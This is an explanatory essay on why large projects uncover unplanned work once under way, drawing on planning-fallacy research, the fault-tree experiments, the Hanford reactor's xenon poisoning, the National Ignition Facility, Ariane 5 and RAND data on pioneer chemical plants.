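# Hidden subproblems: why hard projects turn out harder once work has begun

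## What does it mean to say that a project has hidden subproblems?

Most plans for a large project start as a list of tasks. Someone estimates how long each will take, adds up the estimates and announces a completion date. The date accounts only for the tasks the planner could name at the time. Once the project is under way, people often find that it also needs work that nobody listed. For example, old records may need cleaning before they can be loaded into the new database, or two parts may not fit together even though each matches its drawing. The added work pushes the completion date back.

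Each discovery of this sort is a hidden subproblem: a piece of necessary work that is missing from the plan and comes to light only after the effort has begun. A task that the planners listed and then badly misjudged does not count, however much trouble it causes. The distinction matters for explaining an overrun, which is the amount by which actual time or cost exceeds the estimate. If a team does its tasks one after another, the overrun in time breaks down like this:

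overrun = extra time spent on listed tasks + time spent on unlisted tasks − time set aside for listed tasks that nobody had to do

A project has hidden subproblems if the middle term is above zero. The term may be large or small, and a project can be late without having any hidden subproblems.

### Hofstadter's law and computer chess

Programmers who discuss late projects often cite Hofstadter's law, which the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter coined in his 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*. According to the law, a task always takes longer than expected, "even when you take into account Hofstadter's Law", a wording that Today in Science History traces to page 152. The joke is that a planner who adds three months for surprises will still be late, perhaps because the three months cover only the surprises the planner imagined.

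Hofstadter recalled that in the early days of computer chess, people used to estimate that a computer would be world champion in ten years. When the ten years were up, the day still seemed more than ten years away. Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of artificial intelligence research, made one such forecast. *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958), the published version of an address Simon gave to the Operations Research Society of America in November 1957, predicted that a computer would "be the world's chess champion" within ten years, as quoted in the University at Buffalo's *Philosophy of Computer Science*.

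Simon's ten-year deadline passed in 1967. The following year David Levy, a strong player though well short of world class, bet that no chess computer would beat him in the next ten years. The Computer History Museum's *Levy's Bet* reports that he won the bet in Toronto in 1978 by defeating a program called CHESS 4.7. A computer first beat a reigning world champion in a match in May 1997, almost forty years after Simon's address, when Deep Blue defeated Garry Kasparov by 3.5 to 2.5 (IBM, *Deep Blue*). In an email exchange, *citation needed for your prediction about chess* (Rapaport and Simon, 1998), Simon still called his 1957 predictions a highly successful exercise and wrote that he would make them again for the same reasons.

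The forecast was off by a factor of four, but it is much less clear that hidden subproblems caused the delay. Part of the delay seems to have come from a listed task that turned out to be enormous. According to IBM, a credible chess program of 1962 searched 1,100 positions per second, while Deep Blue searched 200 million, about 180,000 times as many. A forecaster in 1957 could have listed "search faster" without knowing how much faster the search had to be.

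Other work does look like discovery. Deep Blue lost its first match to Kasparov in 1996, four points to two. Davis's *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach* attributes the loss to Kasparov's ability to step back from the game, find the program's weaknesses and exploit them. Before the rematch, the IBM team improved the program's endgame databases and position evaluation, hired more grandmasters as advisers, and developed ways to disguise the computer's strategy. The disguise addressed a problem unrelated to how many positions the computer searched per second, and the team may well have recognised its importance only by playing a champion who adapted.

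Hofstadter's own view of the remaining work erred in the opposite direction, by including a task that nobody had to do. Davis quotes a passage from page 678 of the same book in which Hofstadter guessed that no program devoted only to chess would ever beat everyone. He guessed that a program able to do so would need general intelligence, to the point of getting bored with chess and asking to talk about poetry. Deep Blue won without general intelligence, so that task belongs in the last term of the formula above.

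### The ninety-ninety rule

Early in 1985, Jon Bentley asked readers of his programming column in *Communications of the ACM* for advice short enough to fit on a bumper sticker. He printed the replies that September in *Bumper-Sticker Computer Science*. One reply, titled "Rule of Credibility" and credited to Tom Cargill of Bell Labs, was that the first 90 percent of the code takes up "the first 90 percent of the development time", and the last 10 percent takes up "the other 90 percent".

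The two shares add up to 180 percent. A project with a ten-month plan would therefore take eighteen, and the final tenth of the code would need nine months, as long as everything before it. (Researchers who study project schedules describe a similar pattern, the 90% syndrome, in which a project reaches about 90 percent completion on schedule, stalls, and finishes after about twice the planned time.)

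Cargill may not have invented the rule. Bentley warned that the name beside a saying was usually that of the person who had sent it in, even if that person had credited somebody else. A version about tasks in general, rather than code, appears in *Murphy's laws and corollaries*, a collection that Don Woods last updated in August 1979 and Didier Müller converted for the web in 1995. The web version seems to include later additions, so the rule may not have been in the 1979 collection. The title "Rule of Credibility" did not last, as the Jargon File, a glossary of programmers' slang, notes in its entry *Ninety-Ninety Rule*. The entry adds a related law from the early British computer scientist Douglas Hartree, that the time left until a project's completion "tends to become constant".

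Hofstadter's law and Cargill's ninety-ninety rule are adages that don't rest on measurement. Hofstadter offered an anecdote about chess. Bentley printed Cargill's rule without data and told his readers to take every saying in the column with a grain of salt. He remarked that another contribution, which claimed that a certain method of testing cuts test time in half, would still make its point if the true figure were 30 or 70 percent, and it seems sensible to read Cargill's nineties just as loosely. A single project that finishes on time refutes Hofstadter's "always". People also have more occasion to repeat such sayings when they are late, so the sayings' popularity is poor evidence of how often projects run late.

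More importantly, neither adage explains why projects run late. Cargill's last tenth of the code might take nine months because it contains work that nobody had planned, or because it contains planned work that was very hard. Mary Shaw of Carnegie Mellon University, another contributor to the column, reckoned that less than 10 percent of a system's code serves its ostensible purpose, and that the rest checks data, handles input and output, and does other housekeeping. A planner who thinks only of the purpose could easily leave most of that housekeeping out of the plan. Al Schapira of Bell Labs, who also contributed, pointed instead to planned work, saying that what seems at first to be the easy part "often turns out to be the hard part".

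### Two projects that each take fifteen months

The same delay can have different causes, and it is worth knowing which one is responsible. Suppose a clinic wants to replace its appointment software and lists ten tasks to be done in sequence, each expected to take a month. All ten finish on time, but five more one-month tasks appear that were not on the list, so the project takes fifteen months. A second clinic draws up the same plan. Its list is complete, but every task takes a month and a half, so its project also takes fifteen months.

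Both clinics overrun by five months, but only the first has hidden subproblems, which account for its entire overrun. Someone comparing only the planned and actual dates could not distinguish the two cases, but a manager watching the work would see a clear difference. Suppose one unlisted task surfaces in the first clinic after every two listed ones, and the team deals with it at once. At the end of each quarter, the manager counts the tasks now known and projects a finishing date from the pace so far.

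| End of month | First clinic: tasks done | First clinic: projected length | Second clinic: tasks done | Second clinic: projected length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 of 11 | 11 months | 2 of 10 | 15 months |
| 6 | 6 of 12 | 12 months | 4 of 10 | 15 months |
| 9 | 9 of 13 | 13 months | 6 of 10 | 15 months |
| 12 | 12 of 14 | 14 months | 8 of 10 | 15 months |
| 15 | 15 of 15 | 15 months | 10 of 10 | 15 months |

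The second clinic's whole overrun is predictable from its pace by the end of the first quarter. The first clinic keeps to its planned pace of one task a month, yet every projection before the last is too short. Better estimates of how long each listed task would take would have fixed the second clinic's plan but not helped the first's. Hartree's law describes a worse case, in which the time remaining stays constant. If the listed tasks take as long as estimated, that can happen only when each month of work uncovers another month of work.

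The management researchers De Meyer, Loch and Pich make a similar distinction in *Managing Project Uncertainty*, which studied 16 major projects in a range of industries through interviews and project documents. They call the second clinic's trouble "variation", in which the plan stays detailed and stable while the schedule and budget drift away from it. They distinguish these projects from ones where something comes up that was not in the plan.

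Real overruns are seldom so easy to classify, partly because the classification depends on how finely the planners divided the work. Suppose the task "test the system" ran two weeks over in the second clinic because the testers first had to invent a few hundred imaginary patients. On a list of ten items, that is a slow task, but on a list of fifty, inventing the patients would be an item of its own, and it would count as a hidden subproblem if the planners had left it out. Any figure for the share of overruns caused by hidden subproblems therefore depends on how detailed the list was.

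### Three kinds of hidden subproblem

The first clinic's five extra months could also have gone to different kinds of work. Suppose the clinic spent two months copying old appointments into the new system and training the receptionists, and two more repairing faults found in testing. It spent the fifth dealing with a conflict between the new system and a nearby laboratory's ordering system. Nobody had run the two programs together before the clinic did.

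Copying the records and training the staff are omitted tasks, which are hidden subproblems that the planners could have foreseen from what they knew but left out of the plan. Everyone at the clinic knew that the old appointments existed and that receptionists would use the new software. In *Looking in the right places to identify "unknown unknowns" in projects*, Browning suspects that "many, perhaps even most" of the surprises that derail projects were knowable in advance. He adds that investigations of disasters and overruns commonly find that someone on the project had the crucial knowledge, but it never reached the people in charge. *Reducing Unwelcome Surprises in Project Management*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, describes many supposed unknowns as things that no one has bothered to find out.

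"Perhaps even most" is an expert's judgement, and Browning does not put a number on it. Inquiries of this sort also have the benefit of hindsight. An investigator knows which warning to look for, but before the failure that warning was one of many, most of which came to nothing. One engineer's worry does not show that a reasonable planner would have acted on it.

The faults were foreseeable in kind but not in detail. Anyone who plans a software project knows that testing will uncover faults, but no one can list them beforehand, since a programmer who could name a fault would correct it. Bentley tells a story from the early 1960s about Vic Vyssotsky of Bell Labs, who spent a week speeding up a routine in a compiler (a program that translates other programs into machine instructions) and introduced a bug. The bug surfaced two years later, because nothing had called the routine in more than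 100,000 uses of the compiler. Programmers at the time knew that compilers contain bugs, but that knowledge would not have helped anyone list this one in advance. A planner can still reserve time for such problems as a category. If the clinic had set aside two months for repairs, each fault would still have been a surprise, but the faults would not have caused an overrun.

The clinic could not have foreseen the clash with the laboratory's system, because the information did not exist until it connected the two programs. De Meyer and colleagues count "unforeseen uncertainty" of this sort among the hardest to manage, since a team has to keep planning while it is still learning what the plan should contain. Standard risk management methods are little help, as noted in MIT Sloan Management Review, because they apply only to risks that somebody has already identified.

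The borders between the kinds are soft. Any surprise is foreseeable if the category is broad enough, because "something will go wrong" covers them all. A category is useful to a planner only if it is narrow enough to help estimate how much time to reserve. Trouble between two connected systems is a familiar category, but the clinic had no earlier connection between these two systems on which to base an estimate. The next clinic to link its software to the same laboratory will have the first clinic's experience to go by. For its planners the clash is a known problem, and if they leave it off their list, it will be an omitted task.

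## Why do plans leave out steps that could have been foreseen?

The clinic with the incomplete list left out two tasks that its staff could easily have foreseen: copying the old appointments and training the receptionists. Anyone on the staff would have said that the receptionists needed training if asked, but nobody asked, and whoever wrote the list did not think of it.

The people who read the plan before work began also missed the gap, which seems more surprising because checking a list looks easier than writing one. Psychologists have studied how well people allow for what is missing from a list, using the example of a car that will not start.

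### A fault tree with missing branches

A fault tree is a diagram that sorts the ways something can go wrong into branches. In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) drew one for a car that fails to start, then removed large parts of it to see whether people would allow for what was missing. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) gives the experiment's instructions and main results.

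The full diagram had six main branches, each with specific causes beneath it, such as corroded terminals under "battery". A seventh branch was labeled "all other problems". The researchers asked college students to think of 100 trips delayed by at least a minute because the car would not start, and to say how many of those delays belonged under each branch. One group saw the full diagram, and two other groups saw versions with three of the six main branches missing. The researchers warned every group that the main categories probably did not cover all possibilities.

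Students who allowed for the missing branches would have added those branches' share of the failures to "all other problems", but few seem to have done so. The table gives the average percentage of failures that each group attributed to each branch.

| Branch | Full diagram (93 students) | Starting, ignition and mischief removed (29 students) | Battery, fuel and engine removed (26 students) |
|---|---|---|---|
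| Battery | 26.4 | 43.2 | – |
| Starting system | 19.5 | – | 35.7 |
| Fuel system | 19.3 | 30.9 | – |
| Ignition system | 14.4 | – | 34.3 |
| Other engine problems | 7.6 | 11.6 | – |
| Mischief | 5.1 | – | 7.3 |
| All other problems | 7.8 | 14.0 | 22.7 |
| Correct figure for "all other problems", given the first group's answers | 7.8 | 46.8 | 61.1 |

The students in the second group, who saw a shortened diagram, should have raised their estimate for "all other problems" sixfold, but they did not even double it. They moved only about a sixth of the missing branches' share of failures there and assigned the rest to the branches they could still see. They blamed the battery for 43 percent of failures instead of 26, although they had learned nothing new about batteries. In a follow-up study, people who saw a shortened diagram also thought a car was less likely to fail to start. If plans work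 the same way, a short list of risks makes the total risk look smaller.

The researchers repeated the experiment with professional mechanics, who had about 15 years' experience on average. Sixteen of them saw the diagram without the starting, ignition and mischief branches, and they assigned 21.5 percent of failures to "all other problems". Judging by the answers of 13 mechanics who saw the full diagram, they should have assigned 44.1 percent. Slovic and colleagues describe the mechanics as almost as insensitive to the gaps as lay people. That seems a little harsh, because the mechanics moved about two fifths of the missing branches' share to "all other problems", while the students moved about a sixth. Still, the mechanics who saw the full diagram attributed a quarter of all failures to the ignition. Those who saw the shortened diagram almost certainly knew about ignition trouble too, but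 they allowed too little for it when the diagram did not mention it.

People may have underestimated the missing causes because those causes did not come to mind. They may also have been unsure where a cause belonged, so that someone who thought of a loose wire counted it under "battery" once the ignition branch had been removed. Or they may have trusted the diagram, assuming that whoever drew it would have included anything important. In *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, Russo and Kolzow (1994) tried to separate these explanations by varying how credible the diagram's cover story was, and by separately observing which causes people came up with and how they sorted them. The main problem was that causes did not come to mind, and unclear categories added to it. They could not trace any of the effect to trust in the diagram.

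This fits a broader pattern that psychologists call availability, in which people judge how likely something is by how easily they can recall or imagine it. Slovic and colleagues cite a 1962 study by Kates of people living on flood plains, who tended to treat recent floods as an upper limit on the losses they needed to worry about. A planner who relies on memories of the last project may do something similar. If the clinic's manager last installed software in a new building with no old records, the manager would have no memory of copying records for that project.

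The fault-tree experiment is closer to reviewing a plan than to writing one, since the students were reading someone else's diagram. The diagram also showed causes of failure rather than tasks. Still, the experiment suggests that a second reader with only the list to work from is a weak safeguard.

### Why naming the parts changes the estimate

Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, offered a general account of such results. In their theory, people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can receive different probabilities. Each description has a degree of "support", meaning how strong the evidence for it seems to the person judging. The judged probability that A is true rather than B is the share of the total support that belongs to A:

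P(A rather than B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

The important assumption is about what happens when someone spells out a category. "Homicide" and "homicide by an acquaintance or by a stranger" describe the same events, but the longer phrase may bring to mind cases that the shorter one does not. If H is a category and H₁ and H₂ are its parts, the theory assumes that

s(H) ≤ s(H₁ or H₂) ≤ s(H₁) + s(H₂)

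Listing what a category includes can raise its support or leave it unchanged, but cannot lower it. Suppose a manager compares "something unplanned will delay us", which has a support of 2, with "we will finish on time", which has a support of 6. The manager puts the chance of a delay at 2/(2+6), or 25 percent. A colleague then replaces the first phrase with "a late delivery, a sick programmer, a failed transfer of records, or something else", and its support rises to 4. The manager now puts the chance of a delay at 4/(4+6), or 40 percent, though nothing about the project has changed.

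Conversely, Tversky and Koehler found that spelling out the alternative to an event makes the event seem less likely. A task list describes success in detail, with a date for each step, but everything that might go wrong often shares a single line labelled "contingency". On this theory, the more carefully a team describes how the project will succeed, the less likely a delay will seem, unless the team describes the possible delays just as carefully.

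The theory describes how judgements change, but a higher estimate isn't necessarily more accurate. In the original fault-tree research, people judged a branch more important when it was presented as two separate branches, according to the abstract of *Fault trees*. The split added no new cause of failure. If someone's estimate grows after they break a task into parts, they may have remembered a forgotten step, or they may be giving more weight to steps they had already counted.

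### Listing the steps before estimating

If steps go missing because they don't come to mind, an obvious remedy is to ask people to list the steps before they estimate. Psychologists call this unpacking. Kruger and Evans tested it in *If You Don't Want to Be Late, Enumerate* (2004). *Unpacking Estimates of Task Duration* (Hadjichristidis, Summers and Thomas, 2014) describes one of their studies, in which they asked people how many days they would take to finish their Christmas shopping. Some answered directly, and others first listed everyone they planned to buy a gift for. Those who made the list gave longer estimates overall.

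Unpacking also made predictions less optimistic relative to what happened, according to the review in *Backward planning* (Wiese, Buehler and Griffin, 2016). It helped less when a task had few components, presumably because someone with two gifts to buy has little to forget. Christmas shopping suits the method because people already know who is in their family and only need to recall them.

Hadjichristidis and colleagues found that unpacking can also shorten an estimate. They showed 152 students at the University of Trento a plain dictionary entry and a formatted version of it, and asked how long it would take to turn one into the other. Students asked only this estimated 8.5 minutes on average. When the question also mentioned "special characters", which people regard as slow to insert, the average was 12.7 minutes. When it mentioned italics and boldface instead, the average was 6.2. The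 task was the same each time, and every student could see all the formatting it required. After adjusting for the students' computer skills, the researchers found a significant difference between the italics group and each of the other two. They did not report one between the special-characters group and the students asked the plain question.

A second experiment asked 101 students how long they would need to get ready for a date. Students whose question mentioned the first step, taking off their jogging clothes, estimated 74 minutes on average. Those whose question mentioned the last step, putting on the clothes they had selected, estimated 49, and students with no prompt estimated 58. The students with the last-step prompt listed at least as many activities as the unprompted students, so they had not forgotten more of them, but they allowed about 9 minutes for each instead of 13. The researchers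 think that people who start from the end of a task imagine the earlier steps less fully.

In a third experiment, the question mentioned taking a shower or getting dressed, which people think of anyway, and the estimates did not differ significantly. This is expected if a reminder affects estimates only when it mentions something people would not have thought of. The findings do not contradict the Christmas result, because the researchers chose the reminders in all three experiments, whereas Kruger and Evans let people write their own lists. The experiments do show that a longer description of a task can lower the estimate if the added items are quick. None of the three timed the students doing the task, so it is unknown which group's estimates were the most accurate.

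Other tests have given mixed results. Wiese and colleagues cite two 1997 studies, by Byram and by Connolly and Dean, in which similar methods did not help. Huang (2021) surveyed workers on Amazon's online marketplace for small tasks and found that unpacking a to-do list did not reduce the planning fallacy, the tendency to underestimate how long a task will take despite knowing that similar tasks took longer. A 2023 conference poster by Carney reports that unpacking lengthened estimates only when the uncertainty was a matter of chance.

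Moher's *Tempering optimistic bias in temporal predictions* may contain the most important finding for large projects. Across five studies, unpacking had less effect on estimates for tasks in the distant future than for tasks close at hand, apparently because people think about distant tasks more abstractly. A team planning a four-year project must estimate the last year's work years in advance, so unpacking probably helps least with the part of the plan that has the least detail.

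Asking for more detail can backfire. Wiese and colleagues cite work by Buehler and Griffin (2003) in which people sometimes became more optimistic after making a detailed, concrete plan. They explain that people imagine a task as an idealised sequence of central steps leading to success, and leave out the peripheral ones. Adding detail to the central steps doesn't reveal the missing ones. Asking people about possible problems has also had mixed results, perhaps because people who want to finish soon find reasons to dismiss the problems they think of.

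Wiese and colleagues tried to disrupt the imagined sequence by having people plan backwards. In their first experiment, 232 students imagined it was 2 p.m. and they had a date at 8. Some filled in a timeline from 8 back to 2, while others worked forwards or in whatever order they liked. In all four experiments, people who planned backwards predicted that they would finish later. The fourth also recorded when people actually finished, and the backward planners' predictions were less biased. Their answers to follow-up questions suggest that they paid more attention to obstacles and interruptions, and thought of steps they would otherwise have missed.

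If a programmer loses an afternoon to another job, the project finishes later but takes no extra work, so the interruption is not a hidden subproblem. Wiese and colleagues, drawing partly on a 2012 review by Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen, note that people underestimate their finishing dates more than their working hours. An experiment that measures only finishing dates therefore mixes delays from forgotten steps with delays from interruptions, and will tend to make forgotten steps look more important than they are.

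### Why a working demonstration misleads

A successful demonstration can make an incomplete plan look nearly finished. Suppose the clinic's supplier demonstrates the new software after six weeks of work. A salesperson selects a patient, picks a free slot and presses a button, and the appointment appears in the doctor's calendar. The staff have now seen the software do what they are buying it for, on screens that look like the finished product's.

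The salesperson followed the main path, the steps that occur when everything goes normally. This is the idealised sequence that Wiese and colleagues describe. Nobody cut the network connection halfway through a booking, so the staff did not find out whether the software would lose the appointment or record it twice. The patient was invented and had a complete record, while the clinic's real files include two people with the same name and birthday. The software also ran on a laptop that was not connected to the laboratory's ordering system. Programmers have to write code for all of these situations and could foresee most of that work, but a viewer has little reason to think of it while the demonstration is going well.

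The missing work can be most of the project. Mary Shaw estimates that less than a tenth of a system's code serves its ostensible purpose. If that is roughly right, a supplier could demonstrate everything the software is for with nine tenths of the code still unwritten. The share will vary from system to system, but staff who saw the demonstration would be badly misled about the remaining work even if the share were half.

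Even repeated demonstrations can miss the unusual cases. Suppose one booking in fifty needs unusual treatment. If the salesperson makes ten bookings at random, the chance that none of them is unusual is 0.98¹⁰, or about 82 percent. Yet a clinic that takes 200 bookings a day would get about four unusual ones. Salespeople also do not choose at random, since they have every reason to pick examples that work. Slovic and colleagues describe a similar error among bad drivers, who speed and tailgate on trip after trip without an accident and conclude that they are unusually skilled. A short, smooth drive by an early self-driving car is weak evidence for the same reason.

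Testing each part separately can also miss problems in how the parts are put together. Slovic and colleagues give the example of the nuclear plant at Browns Ferry, Alabama, which had five emergency systems for cooling the reactor core. A single fire damaged all five because their electrical cables were too close together. An engineer could have confirmed that each system worked on its own without discovering the problem with the cables.

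Demonstrations are still useful when the main doubt is whether the central idea works at all. Someone who doubted that a computer could play respectable chess would have learned a great deal from watching one do it. Planners go wrong when they treat a demonstration as a measure of how much work remains.

### What unpacking cannot recover

Unpacking works by prompting memory, so it can recover only what the planner already knows. If the clinic's manager had spent an hour breaking "install the new software" into parts, the list would probably have included both copying the records and training the receptionists.

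A group can foresee more steps than one person can. Browning observed that someone on a troubled project often had the crucial knowledge, so it may help to ask the receptionists and the laboratory staff for their own lists. A receptionist may know about the two patients who share a name and birthday when the manager does not. But pooled lists include only what someone in the group already knows, and before the clinic connected its software to the laboratory's, nobody at either place knew that the two programs would clash.

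## Why do first-of-a-kind efforts reveal some obstacles only once under way?

A project is the first of its kind if no completed project has used the same technology at the same scale for the same purpose. Engineers on such projects meet surprises like the clinic's clash with the laboratory, but on a much larger scale. The first plutonium factory was one, and AI alignment, the work of making AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend, may be another.

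People who attempt something for the first time can use theory, laboratory samples and smaller machines as guides. Each of these differs in some way from what they finally build, and the surprises tend to come from those differences. Two well-documented examples date from 1944, during the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build an atomic bomb.

### The reactor that stopped by itself

The B Reactor at Hanford, in Washington State, was the world's first production-scale nuclear reactor, built to make plutonium for bombs. In a reactor, uranium nuclei split and release neutrons, which split more nuclei. The reaction continues only if each split leads, on average, to at least one more, so anything that absorbs too many neutrons will stop it.

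The chemical company DuPont, which built and ran the reactor, had two earlier ones to learn from. Enrico Fermi's Chicago Pile-1 first ran in December 1942, and a pilot plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, began producing plutonium in November 1943. According to Voices of the Manhattan Project's *B Reactor*, the new reactor was designed to run at 250 million watts, more than a million times the power of Fermi's pile. It was also cooled by water rather than air, which the pilot plant used.

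B Reactor started up on 26 September 1944 and stopped the next day, as the Los Alamos Daily Post's *How B Reactor Worked And Its Mysterious Failure* recounts. Crawford Greenewalt of DuPont plotted the readings that night and recognised the pattern of radioactive decay. According to the Nuclear Museum's *The Control Room*, the physicist John Wheeler then proposed that radioactive iodine, which forms when uranium splits, was decaying into a kind of xenon that absorbs neutrons. Fermi's calculations confirmed this. After the reactor stopped, the xenon decayed, and the reaction restarted until more xenon built up.

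The smaller reactors had made xenon too, but too little for anyone to notice its effect. A nucleus of xenon-135 either captures a neutron, which harms the chain reaction, or decays first, which does not. Its half-life is about nine hours, so when neutrons are scarce, nearly all the xenon decays harmlessly. Let φ be the neutron flux, the number of neutrons crossing a square centimetre each second, and let φ₀ be the flux at which a xenon nucleus is as likely to capture a neutron as to decay. Once the xenon has reached a steady level,

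poisoning, as a share of its maximum = φ / (φ + φ₀)

At a thousandth of φ₀, the poisoning is about 0.1 percent of its maximum, but at φ₀ it is 50 percent. An operator could run a low-power reactor for months without learning that a high-power one would stop within a day.

Wheeler had worried beforehand that some fission product might absorb too many neutrons, so the kind of problem was foreseeable, though its size was not. Physicists measure how readily a nucleus absorbs neutrons in units called barns. The Nuclear Museum gives about 50,000 barns as the largest value known at the time and about 3.5 million for xenon-135. Even a cautious designer who assumed that some fission product would match the strongest absorber then known would have underestimated xenon-135 by a factor of about 70.

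### Plutonium from a reactor

The weapon designers at Los Alamos, New Mexico, had also run into a surprise a few months earlier. They planned to make a bomb by firing one piece of plutonium into another from a gun. If a stray neutron set off the chain reaction before the two pieces had fully met, the bomb would blow itself apart with only a small explosion. Stray neutrons can come from spontaneous fission, in which a heavy nucleus splits without any outside cause, so the designers needed to know how often this happened in plutonium.

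The first plutonium samples were tiny amounts made with cyclotrons, machines that accelerate particles into a target. Spontaneous fission in these samples was rare enough for a very fast gun to work. In the spring of 1944, Emilio Segrè's group at Los Alamos measured plutonium from the Oak Ridge pilot reactor and found a much higher rate. Plutonium in a reactor spends weeks surrounded by neutrons, and some of its nuclei absorb one without splitting. This turns plutonium-239 into plutonium-240, which undergoes spontaneous fission far more often. Hanford's plutonium would contain even more plutonium-240, because the fuel there would spend longer in a stronger neutron flux.

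A gun fast enough to bring the plutonium together before the extra neutrons set off the chain reaction too early would have been too long for any available bomber. Separating the two kinds of plutonium would have required another enormous plant, since their nuclei differ by only one neutron in about 240 particles. In July 1944 Los Alamos gave up the plutonium gun.

Physicists knew before 1944 that plutonium could absorb a neutron without splitting. They did not know how much plutonium-240 this would form or how fast it would fission, and they could not measure either without a sample from a reactor. Still, they found the problem before Hanford had made any plutonium, and a year before the first bomb. Building a smaller version first exposes only the problems that occur at that scale, and the pilot reactor at Oak Ridge was powerful enough to reveal the problem with plutonium-240 but not the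 one with xenon.

### One fault behind another

Some obstacles stay hidden because a worse one masks them. The National Ignition Facility, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, uses 192 laser beams to crush a small capsule of hydrogen fuel until the nuclei fuse. Its first campaign aimed to reach ignition by the end of September 2012 but failed. On 5 December 2022, the facility first got more fusion energy out of a target than the lasers had delivered to it, producing 3.15 megajoules from 2.05 megajoules of laser light.

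In the 2012 experiments the imploding shell was unstable, and plastic from the capsule mixed into the hot fuel and cooled it. The researchers reshaped the laser pulse, which made the implosion steadier but compressed the fuel less. By 2014 the output had risen from a few kilojoules to about 26. The main obstacles then became lopsided implosions and the scar left on the capsule by the thin membrane that held it in place.

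The team replaced the plastic capsules with diamond ones and put less gas in the metal cylinder around them, which made the implosion easier to keep round, and output roughly doubled. The next problem was the tube for filling the capsule with fuel, which was already thinner than a human hair but still sent a jet of material into the centre. With narrower tubes, better diamond and larger capsules, a shot in August 2021 produced about 1.35 megajoules. Attempts to repeat it fell well short, largely because small flaws in the capsules now had a large effect. A thicker capsule and a little more laser energy finally brought success.

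A simplified machine shows why the faults appeared in this order. Suppose its output is whatever its worst fault allows, and it has three faults that limit it to 3, 30 and 60 units. The machine produces 3 units. An engineer who repairs the second fault first will see no improvement and may decide that it was harmless. After the first repair the output jumps to 30, which looks like great progress, and only then does the second fault make a difference. Real implosions are messier, since several faults can reduce the output together, but a small defect is similarly hard to study while a large one is ruining every shot. (Ordinary projects also discover errors late, often because people report work as finished before anyone has checked it.)

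Part of the ten-year delay came from a problem the designers already knew about. Physicists had known for decades that implosions are unstable, and the designers had set strict limits on how rough a capsule could be. They had planned for the task of making a smooth enough capsule but underestimated how smooth it had to be. The membrane's scar is closer to a hidden subproblem, because it created work on a component that was there only to hold the capsule still.

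### When good parts fail together

On 4 June 1996, Europe's new Ariane 5 rocket broke up about 40 seconds into its first flight. Its engineers had reused a guidance unit that had worked well on the older Ariane 4. The new rocket gained horizontal speed much faster, so a number in the unit's software grew too large for the space reserved for it. The backup unit, which ran identical software, failed first, and the main unit shut down moments later for the same reason.

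The shutdown alone would not necessarily have made the rocket turn sharply. But the failed guidance unit sent a diagnostic message to the main computer, which treated it as flight data and swung the engine nozzles hard over. Both the unit and the computer were following their own rules. The calculation that overflowed served no purpose after lift-off on Ariane 5.

The official inquiry, led by the mathematician Jacques-Louis Lions, found that the engineers could have exposed the fault on the ground by running the guidance unit through a simulated Ariane 5 flight. They already knew the planned flight path, so the missing test was an omitted task by the definition used so far, even though it took a launch to reveal the fault. Xenon poisoning was different, since only a powerful reactor could have shown its full effect. Problems with how parts work together are often easier to find early, if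 someone tests the parts together before the final attempt.

John Salvatier stated the wider idea informally in his 2017 essay *Reality Has a Surprising Amount of Detail*. In one of his examples, building a staircase looks like a matter of fixing boards together until the builder has to cut them at the right angles and discovers that the wood is not straight. He adds that people stop noticing such details once they have learned them, which may explain why an experienced carpenter's instructions still leave a beginner stuck. Building stairs is a first-of-a-kind effort only for someone who has never done it before. Salvatier offers examples rather than measurements, so planners can't use his essay to estimate how much extra work to expect.

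### What 44 pioneer plants cost

The best measurements come from the chemical industry. For *Understanding Cost Growth and Performance Shortfalls in Pioneer Process Plants*, Merrow, Phillips and Myers (1981) collected data on 44 plants in the United States and Canada for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. Thirty-four companies supplied confidential records of each plant's estimated cost, actual cost and output. The US Department of Energy paid for the work to learn how far to trust the estimates for synthetic fuel plants.

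The researchers first removed the effects of inflation, new regulations, strikes, bad weather and decisions to change what a plant would make. Together these accounted for only about a quarter of the average shortfall in the estimates, though people in the industry often blamed them for overruns. After the adjustment, the earliest estimates still averaged only 49 percent of the final cost, although estimators at that stage usually promised to be within 40 percent either way. The latest class of estimates averaged 93 percent of the final cost.

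Merrow and colleagues measured novelty in several ways. The table shows how each measure correlates with two outcomes: the ratio of estimated to actual cost, and output in the second half-year after start-up as a share of design capacity. A negative number in the first column means that cost estimates tended to be further below actual costs when projects were more novel.

| Measure | Estimated cost ÷ actual cost (106 estimates) | Output (43 plants) |
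|---|---|---|
| Share of capital cost in commercially unproven technology | −0.53 | −0.33 |
| Number of new process steps | −0.44 | −0.67 |
| New steps as a share of all steps | −0.35 | −0.51 |
| New links between proven steps | −0.12 | −0.29 |
| Share of heat and material flow equations based on earlier plants | +0.28 | +0.76 |
| First commercial use of the technology in the US or Canada | −0.30 | −0.53 |

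They then combined the most useful measures into a formula for the ratio of estimated to actual cost:

ratio = 1.122 − 0.00297N − 0.02125I − 0.01137C + 0.00111E − kD

N is the percentage of the estimated cost that goes on unproven technology. I is a rating, from 0 to 5, of the trouble that engineers had with impurities during development, and C is the number of linked process steps. E is the percentage of three minor cost items that the estimate included. D is a rating of how fully planners have defined the project, from 2 (thoroughly) to 8 (barely). The multiplier k is 0.0401 for a process that has reached the demonstration stage and 0.0636 for one still in research and development.

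Suppose two plants each have six steps, an E of 33 and a D of 6. The first uses a proven process throughout and has had no trouble with impurities. The formula gives a ratio of 0.85, so the plant should cost about 18 percent more than its estimate. In the second, half the cost is for unproven technology, the impurity rating is 3 and the process is still in development. Its ratio is 0.50, so it should cost about twice its estimate. Poor definition adds to the overrun at both plants, but it adds more at the one with the new process.

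The formula explained 83 percent of the variation in the ratio and came within 10 percentage points for 88 of the 106 estimates. A similar formula for output explained 90 percent of the variation among plants. Each new process step reduced expected output by almost 10 percent of design capacity. The nine plants with no new steps averaged 94 percent of capacity, and the others averaged 66. Plants that handled solids reached only 49 percent, compared with 84 percent for those that handled liquids and gases.

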